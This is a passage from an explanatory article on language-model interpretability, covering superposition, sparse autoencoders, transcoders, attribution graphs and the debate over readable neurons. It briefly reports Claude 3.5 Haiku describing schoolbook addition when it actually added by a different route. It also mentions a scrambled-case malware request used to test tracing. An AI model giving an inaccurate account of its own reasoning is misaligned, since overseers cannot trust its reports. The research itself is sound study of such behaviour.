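| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are active, the network misses both and wrongly detects feature 2, which is absent. Such errors matter little if features rarely occur together. If each feature is active 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on about 8 per cent of inputs. If each is active half of the time, the figure rises to 81 per cent.

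The pentagon also shows why a neuron can respond to unrelated things. If the two numbers are the activations of two neurons, features 1, 2 and 5 all raise the first neuron's activation, even if they are unrelated. V4-Pro's state has 7,168 numbers for each token, and a space with that many dimensions can hold many more than 7,168 directions with only small overlaps. These overlaps cause little interference when few features are active at once, and few texts are about tax law, the Colosseum and rabbits together.

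Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition only in toy networks and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Some researchers think that single neurons in real models are readable enough without the idea of superposition. But if superposition does occur in real models, their features are mixed together in a structured way that a suitable method could separate.

### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

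A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations to find such directions. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder takes an activation x from the model and computes how strongly each feature in a large dictionary is present. The list f is much longer than x, but most of its entries should be zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The b terms are fixed offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

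loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which stops the network from simply switching every feature off. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total feature activation. Without this penalty, the network could rebuild each activation from hundreds of features, and individual features would not have to be meaningful. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers also have to limit the length of the decoder's directions, because the network could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

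The penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose x is exactly one unit of feature 1 and λ is 0.1. An activation of 1 reconstructs x perfectly and gives a loss of 0.1. An activation of 0.95 gives a slightly lower loss, 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0975, so training produces the smaller value. Later versions of the method use other penalties and thresholds to reduce this error.

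The autoencoder's features are identified only by number, so researchers label each one by reading the texts on which it is most active, much as Geva and colleagues did for neurons. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company used a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model in October 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, in May 2024. Both experiments produced many features that people could interpret. The second showed that the method worked on a large model, but a list of features does not explain how the model gets from a question to an answer.

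### Replacing neurons with a transcoder

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for tracing a computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that an autoencoder feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. Following a feature back through all of these neurons produces a circuit that is either too large to study or mixes what happens on a particular text with what happens in general.

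Their alternative is a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity penalty, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the activation it was given. Its features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. This keeps circuits short, because a single feature can replace a chain of similar features passing the same information from layer to layer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features. An average of 235 features were active for each token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per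 cent.

Replacing all the feed-forward neurons with the features produces a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. The researchers used only prompts on which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure would probably be different for ordinary text.

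### Building and pruning an attribution graph

For a single prompt, researchers can correct the replacement model's errors and trace how its features interact. Ameisen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record which transcoder features are active at each token.
2. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, add the difference as a fixed "error node". The corrected replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
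3. Hold the attention weights and the rescaling of the numbers at the values they had in the original run. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product: the activation of the source feature times a weight.
4. Draw a node for each active feature, input token, error and likely output token, and an edge for each direct effect. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.
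5. Work out how much each node influences the output along all paths, and remove those that matter little.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

In an invented example, suppose a "Texas" feature receives 6 units of input from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from a "state" feature and 3 from an error node, so 60 per cent of its input comes from "Dallas". If "Texas" supplies half of the input to the output "Austin" and "Dallas" directly supplies another 10 per cent, the total influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. The error node, whose meaning is unknown, has an influence of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

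Pruning keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. For one prompt about an acronym, the usual setting left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236. The completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from identified sources rather than errors, was 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the larger one.

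The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about how the original model works. To test it, researchers strengthen or suppress features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state and then its capital. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both. In their attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". A direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin".

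When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. The features that promote capitals in general stayed largely unchanged. Suppressing those features made the model give answers that were not capitals.

In a more specific test, the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model. They first ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find the features that represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas could not explain this, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and the answer followed the substituted state. The experiment does not show how much the direct path contributes when the features are left unchanged.

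### Adding 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows parallel paths that together give 95. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "add something near 57" and "the sum is near 92". Another computes the last digit, with a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and that promotes answers ending in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The estimate of the size remained, but the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The experiment is therefore better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of the last digit.

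The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because a part identified in one setting had a predictable effect in a very different one.

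Addition is also unusually easy to study. The researchers could try all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. Earlier, when they relied on samples of ordinary text, they had mislabelled several features, including a "6 plus 9" feature that they thought meant "the sum ends in 5". They expect such mistakes to be worse for features connected with behaviour such as refusing a request, because nobody can list all the cases.

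When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but the model didn't use it. The graph for its answer showed the same features as before. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process.

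### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The researchers also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to pick a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point made the model write a line ending in "habit". The earlier words in the line also changed to lead up to the new ending. The same intervention at other tokens had no such effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases.

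The interventions show that a representation of a line's last word can shape the line before the model writes it, which is what "planning" means here. The model may not always plan, however. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model had not planned the others or because the transcoder had not captured the features.

The rhyme also shows why a researcher might start from learned features. Simpler tools can test whether "rabbit" is present at the line break, but only if the researcher already suspects it is there. Lindsey and colleagues say that key mechanisms in a graph can become visible in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, not counting further validation.

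### About a quarter of prompts

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call this a rough figure, and they judged for themselves what was satisfying. The published examples are all successes, and even these explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The 50 per cent reported for the 18-layer model is a separate measure of how often the uncorrected replacement model chose the same next token as the original model.

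Error nodes are one reason tracing can fail. In one test, the researchers wrote a request for malware in a scrambled mixture of capital and small letters, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text of this kind in training.

Another problem is that the graphs show only active features. Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher must know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but inactive features appear in the graph only if someone picks them from tens of millions and adds them.

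Features can also be too specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Larger transcoders had more specific features. Researchers deal with this by grouping features by hand, which takes time and depends on their judgement.

A replacement model can also produce the correct output by a different route from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph predicted fairly well what happened when they switched the first one off, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they compared the effects of changes in the replacement and original models, those effects diverged over successive layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies one reason. In a toy model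 with a known circuit, a cross-layer transcoder gave the right output but turned a computation of several steps into a sum of single steps. The sparsity penalty encouraged this wrong explanation because it needed fewer active features.

Finally, each graph covers a single prompt, while the team's long-term aim is a map that holds for all prompts. The transcoder's weights between features do not depend on the prompt, but millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. This made most of the connections hard to interpret, except in narrow areas such as addition.

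Other groups can now look for such circuits. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several teams have re-implemented attribution graphs, including for open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

### Explaining where attention heads look

The original graphs showed what information attention heads moved between tokens, but not why the heads attended to those tokens. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph showed that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" had occurred earlier, but not how the second "Aunt" led the model to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B and did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

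In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an account of this step. A head computes a score for each pair of tokens by comparing their states. If each state is a sum of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features, one from each token:

score = sum over all pairs of (activation of feature i) × (activation of feature j) × (how well the head matches i with j)

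With 50 active features at each token, there are 2,500 pairs, which the researchers rank by size. The formula leaves out some terms, including a fixed offset and the part of each state that the features do not reconstruct.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, one set of heads marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads matched names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads to do this, probably because other heads take over when some stop working.

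For the multiple-choice question, the relevant attention heads attended to the date on which a "correct answer" feature was active, which was 1945. Moving this feature to another date changed the model's choice. The team had guessed at this mechanism in March but had no way to check it.

The drawback of this improvement is that effects passing through feed-forward layers are no longer simple products, because the researchers went back to sparse autoencoders to keep track of individual heads. Attention to one token also depends on how the other tokens score, since a head that attends more to one attends less to the rest. The method can show why a token scored highly, but researchers still have to search by hand for the reasons why others did not.

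Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) that the field still lacked tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Their method divides the space in which an attention head compares two tokens into a few components that people can interpret. Attention scores are high when features of the two tokens align within one of these components.

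### Features that lie on a curve

A dictionary of separate features suits things that are either present or absent, such as a mention of Texas. It is less suited to quantities, such as the length of a line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, which don't directly give the length of a line, so it has to count the characters in the current line. It also has to compare that count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

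The researchers found ten features for the character count. Each was active over a range, for example from 35 to 55 characters or from 45 to 65, and for most counts, two were active at once. They also averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between them. The ten features marked positions along this curve.

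A curve of this kind is a compromise between giving each count its own perpendicular direction, which would take 150 dimensions, and placing the counts along a straight line, which would not separate them well enough. The model represents the text's line width on a second curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that the two match best when a certain number of characters remain in the line.

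To test this, the researchers removed the six dimensions from an early layer. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks, while its other predictions changed little. They also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the model's state with the average state for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues say that separate features impose a "complexity tax", because they break up a simple object into many pieces and interactions. The features can still be useful. The team first tried to solve the problem without them and made little progress, partly because it was testing for the wrong quantities. Describing the curve also took researchers a lot of time, and the approach is hard to apply when nobody knows in advance which quantity to look for.

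The finding does not extend to every ordered quantity. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves representing bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They found simple curves when the model could work out the quantity from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from several places or extract a meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

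### Taking apart the parameters

Autoencoders and transcoders approximate a model's activations with a separate network. Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's own parameters into pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the pieces add up to the original parameters, that as few as possible be needed on any given input, and that each be as simple as possible. This approach might avoid splitting features, and it would replace the unclear notion of a feature with that of a mechanism the model uses.

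In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stronger version, VPD, to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each table of weights as a sum of simple tables, each of which detects one direction in its input and adds one direction to the output, like the neuron in the "Rome" example but without a threshold.

Another network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. The rest should be removable in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the score of "Rome" and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removed them together would count both as unused. Removing only one changes the score, so under this rule the model needs both. There are too many combinations to try, so the training procedure searches for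 the removals that change the output most and adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

The procedure produced about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Many had roles that people could recognise. The method also works on attention layers, where it found pieces spread over several heads. One pair of pieces, for example, detects "it" followed by a form of the verb "to be". The researchers also edited the parameters by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, in a way they could foresee.

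The pieces do not yet reproduce the model well. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. After 20 steps of a search for harmful removals, its output differed from the original's by 0.83, on a scale where zero means identical. After 160 steps, it differed by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is not robust to 160 steps, though they don't think complete resistance to such searches would be desirable.

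On the feed-forward layers, the method needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same accuracy when each was trained in its usual way. It no longer had a clear lead when the researchers trained the methods for the same goals, although the transcoders did worse on goals they had not been trained for. In a forum post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". V4-Pro has about 24,000 times as many parameters as the model they took apart.

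## The view that single neurons are already readable

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they believed a model's neurons were too tangled to study directly. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that they were mistaken and that most neurons are readable as they are.

Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, now thinks that people can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could experiment on the network itself without first training a second network to untangle it. Some of the earlier evidence against this view came from his own work. He and Chris Olah found the circuit that first illustrated superposition, and he later started a project at OpenAI in which researchers could interpret very few of a language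 model's neurons.

### Cats, cars and dogs in an image model

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron responds to a single feature, which is easy to miss when sorting the images that activate it by the objects in them.

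In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a circuit that ran from a car feature into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neurons do this. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. His objection is a good one, because storing a feature is useful only if something retrieves it. The toy network that compressed five features into two numbers also had a step that recovered all five. But one misread circuit in an image model does not show that superposition is absent from language models.

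The third piece of evidence was that researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made those layers look even less coherent. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with changes that designers have since introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

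He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a more direct test of superposition. If a network that runs short of neurons packs unrelated things together, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata found that their neurons covered broader categories instead. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has a neuron for each kind. Language models could still behave differently, because the toy networks packed features together only when the features were rare, and many names and quotations in a language model's training text are rarer than cars in a photo collection.

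### How a neuron gets from "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to more than one thing. He attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond during training to something related to its original trigger, then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two triggers with no obvious connection. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, which had also come to respond to related things.

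Whether a neuron's triggers are related matters more to his argument than how many there are. If a network packs features together arbitrarily, knowing nine of a neuron's triggers doesn't help a researcher find the tenth. But if each trigger grew out of another, the tenth should be related to one of the nine, so the researcher knows roughly where to look.

A determined person can find a link between almost any two things, so a link that someone proposes after seeing the triggers is weak evidence. Following the neuron through training is a better test, because it could show that the proposed intermediate step never existed. Even then, the explanation works mostly in hindsight, since few people who knew only that a neuron detected "iy" would have predicted "do it yourself".

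### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

Two results from 2023 had made neurons in language models look hopeless. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, give very different figures:

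| Share of neuron poles | Judgement |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron in a current model computes two weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to the first, and multiplies the result by the second to get its activation. For example, the second sum might be −2. If the first sum is 3, the function turns it into about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts its output pattern. If the first sum is −3, the function gives only −0.14, so the activation is about 0.28 and the neuron adds very little of the pattern. The first sum therefore works as a gate, and when the gate is open, the second sum determines the activation's sign.

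The audits count each neuron's two poles separately, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and an unrelated thing when negative can count as two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles would be clean in 81 per cent of neurons, but some of those neurons would still have two different jobs.

Cammarata warns that the figures also depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Including these responses adds related jobs to each neuron's list. The auditing tool also reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but these were often cases in which "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding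 text. In small samples of neurons that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures.

He kept a number in the essay mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough indication. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent certainly does not measure progress, because the models, the tools and the criteria all changed.

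### Removing the weak activations

In November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion to the essay, with Cammarata as a co-author. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, this model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts. A component called a router chooses a few experts for each token, and one shared expert is always on.

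The researchers first tested which activations the model needs. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

Different neurons are strongly active on different tokens, so this does not mean that the model could do without 92 per cent of its neurons. A small average increase could also hide a large failure on a few tokens. If the whole increase in this example fell on one token in a hundred, the probability of the correct token there would drop by a factor of about 330.

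In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that the 92.2 per cent figure also leaves out the shared expert. The test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and all of those in the shared expert. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. That is still a minority, but inneratom-ai also found that larger models need more neurons per token in absolute terms.

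Its other objection concerns the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective when inneratom-ai measured them only on the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, which means that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. Nobody has yet reported this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The objection doesn't affect the figures for Qwen3-32B, which has no router.

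Tigges and colleagues conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so they concentrate on strong activations in the rest of the study.

### Grouping a neuron's firings by what they do

A list of the texts that activate a neuron can be misleading, because texts on different subjects may call for the same computation. Tigges and colleagues therefore group a neuron's firings by the circuit they serve:

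1. Find texts on which the neuron fires strongly.
2. For each one, trace which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the output. Together these form a subcircuit.
3. Put similar subcircuits into the same group, called a mode.
4. Describe what the neuron does in each mode.

Most of the neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for "tornado", possibly because the two words share an ending.

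The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their result is closer than it first appears to that of *NeuronScope* (2026), which starts from the premise that many neurons respond to several distinct and often unrelated patterns. *NeuronScope* argues that a single description of such a neuron is too vague. Describing each mode separately avoids this problem. The number of modes a neuron has will depend partly on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one, just as Cammarata's figures depend on what counts as one job.

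### Testing the written descriptions

A description of a neuron is useful if it helps someone predict what the neuron will do on a new text. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the first test, a judge model received the description and a passage of text, and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the non-firing passages were random text. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron for Colorado were wrongly described as a neuron for American states, the judge would still do well, because most random passages mention no state. The test would reveal the mistake only if it included passages about other states, such as Utah.

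Strong activations are also rare in ordinary text, which makes even a 5 per cent error rate a serious problem. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 1 passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the neuron fires strongly. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that strongly activate the neuron, and wrongly flag 4,995 others. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron.

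In a second, harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and then replaced the missing activations with ones simulated from the description, token by token. In the range of strong activations, the simulation repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The share of the total damage repaired may be lower. If only 80 per cent was repairable, for instance, the simulation repaired 58 per cent of the total. This result is better evidence than the first test, because a description has to get the strength and timing of the activations roughly right to repair the output. However, it concerns one neuron at a time, so we cannot infer from it how well the model would work if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once and their errors combined.

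For the third test, the researchers used the descriptions to write new text. The neurons fired more strongly on this text than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague or accidental description would be unlikely to lead to such text. But the test shows only that the description identifies one thing that activates the neuron, and it may leave out others.

### Circuits made of neurons

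Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between circuits built from neurons and circuits built from autoencoder features had used the wrong numbers. In those comparisons the neuron circuits were much larger, which suggested that every task needed too many neurons and that readable neurons would therefore be of limited use.

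The earlier studies had measured the output of the feed-forward layer, which is the sum of the patterns from all its neurons. If one neuron adds (0, −1, 2) to the state and another adds (1, 1, −2), the output is (1, 0, 0). The third number is zero, although both neurons changed it by 2. Looking at the output one number at a time therefore does not reveal what either neuron did. When the researchers used the activations of the neurons themselves, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

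They also changed how they ranked the neurons. Their method, RelP, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two versions of a sentence by how sensitive the output is to that neuron. It holds attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed, much as an attribution graph does. The older method, Integrated Gradients, estimates the same kind of effect from several intermediate points and is noisier in deep models. With RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as autoencoder circuits.

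The main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to pick the highest-ranked neurons, then tested those neurons on 40 other pairs, using two measures. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points higher than "is", and the gap disappears when every neuron is set to its average activation.

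- For faithfulness, only the neurons in the circuit keep their real activations. If "are" still leads by 3.8, the score is 3.8/4 = 0.95, where 1 is perfect.
- For completeness, only the neurons in the circuit are set to their averages. If the lead falls to 0.2, the score is 0.2/4 = 0.05, where 0 is perfect.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. Arora and colleagues tested the original model, so they had no error nodes and no replacement model whose behaviour might differ. They also repeated the Dallas experiment from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama, they found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer.

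These results show that neurons can be as good as learned features for locating a computation, but even a small circuit could consist of neurons whose meaning nobody can describe. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow and regular task, and 40 test pairs built from templates are very different from ordinary conversation.

### One neuron that adds "John" to two unrelated facts

A neuron can fire on unrelated texts and still have the same effect on the model's output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire.

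One example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection between these subjects is clear only from the output, where the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The neuron's gate is open only for its negative activations, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output pattern.

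The study used this approach to revisit three objections to working with neurons. The first is that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, which is a different measure from Cammarata's 90 per cent. The "John" neuron has two unrelated triggers and one output, so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs but not by its output. Its output shows what it does to an answer, but predicting when it will act still requires knowing its triggers.

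Another objection is that a model may represent a concept differently from one layer to the next, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. The researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons, and the study's results partly support this. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The fact is therefore readable in the sense that each neuron's contribution makes sense. Still, no single neuron can be identified as the part that holds the fact, and an engineer who wanted to know how the model could fail on it would have to consider the neurons together. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone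 and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons can also help auditors find hidden behaviours.

### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on transcoders, thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Nanda also called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher, saying the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand only a tiny fraction of how the best models work, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

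All three were responding to the essay, three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their tests. Those tests are some evidence against the charge that the essay was only a hunch, at least for one model. They do less to address Nanda's objection, because part of the case was already known. As early as 2020, Geva and colleagues had found recognisable patterns in what makes neurons fire, and Arora and colleagues had shown that neuron circuits could be small. Tigges and colleagues say they are building on a growing body of work. The newer and more contentious claim is that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons.

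Shortly before the essay appeared, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) restated the case for superposition in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They hold that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. They add that even perfectly clean features would have to share the residual stream, which can create large weights between them that are useless or even harmful.

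Neurons pass information through the same stream, so clean neurons would have the same problem. V4-Pro has about 10,000 neurons for every number in a token's state, so each neuron's output pattern will overlap slightly with the input weights of a great many others, whether or not they ever work together. Tigges and colleagues avoid this by tracing connections on actual texts, but this limits their findings to similar texts.

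Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts superposition in the residual stream but rejects it for neurons. She argues that using superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also argues that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. Finally, she points out that when Bushnaq and colleagues took apart the parameters of a small model, they found fewer working pieces in the feed-forward layers than there were neurons. If the neurons were packed with extra mechanisms, one would expect more pieces. However, the pieces did not reproduce that model very well.

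Cammarata concedes that some people have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The second point is a large concession, because ten neurons that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and a person who understands each neuron separately may not know what each combination does.

In a LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts Goodfire's results but points out that one original purpose of interpretability was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones unlike the training data. Researchers describe a neuron based on the texts on which they have seen it fire, so the description may give no warning if an unusual prompt activates the neuron for some other reason.

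## The view that useful partial readings matter more than complete explanations

In 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team argues that researchers should choose a concrete problem, start with the simplest method that might solve it, and measure whether it did. A partial reading of a language model may be enough to answer a question about it, just as an engineer can read a boiler's pressure from a gauge without knowing how every part of the boiler works.

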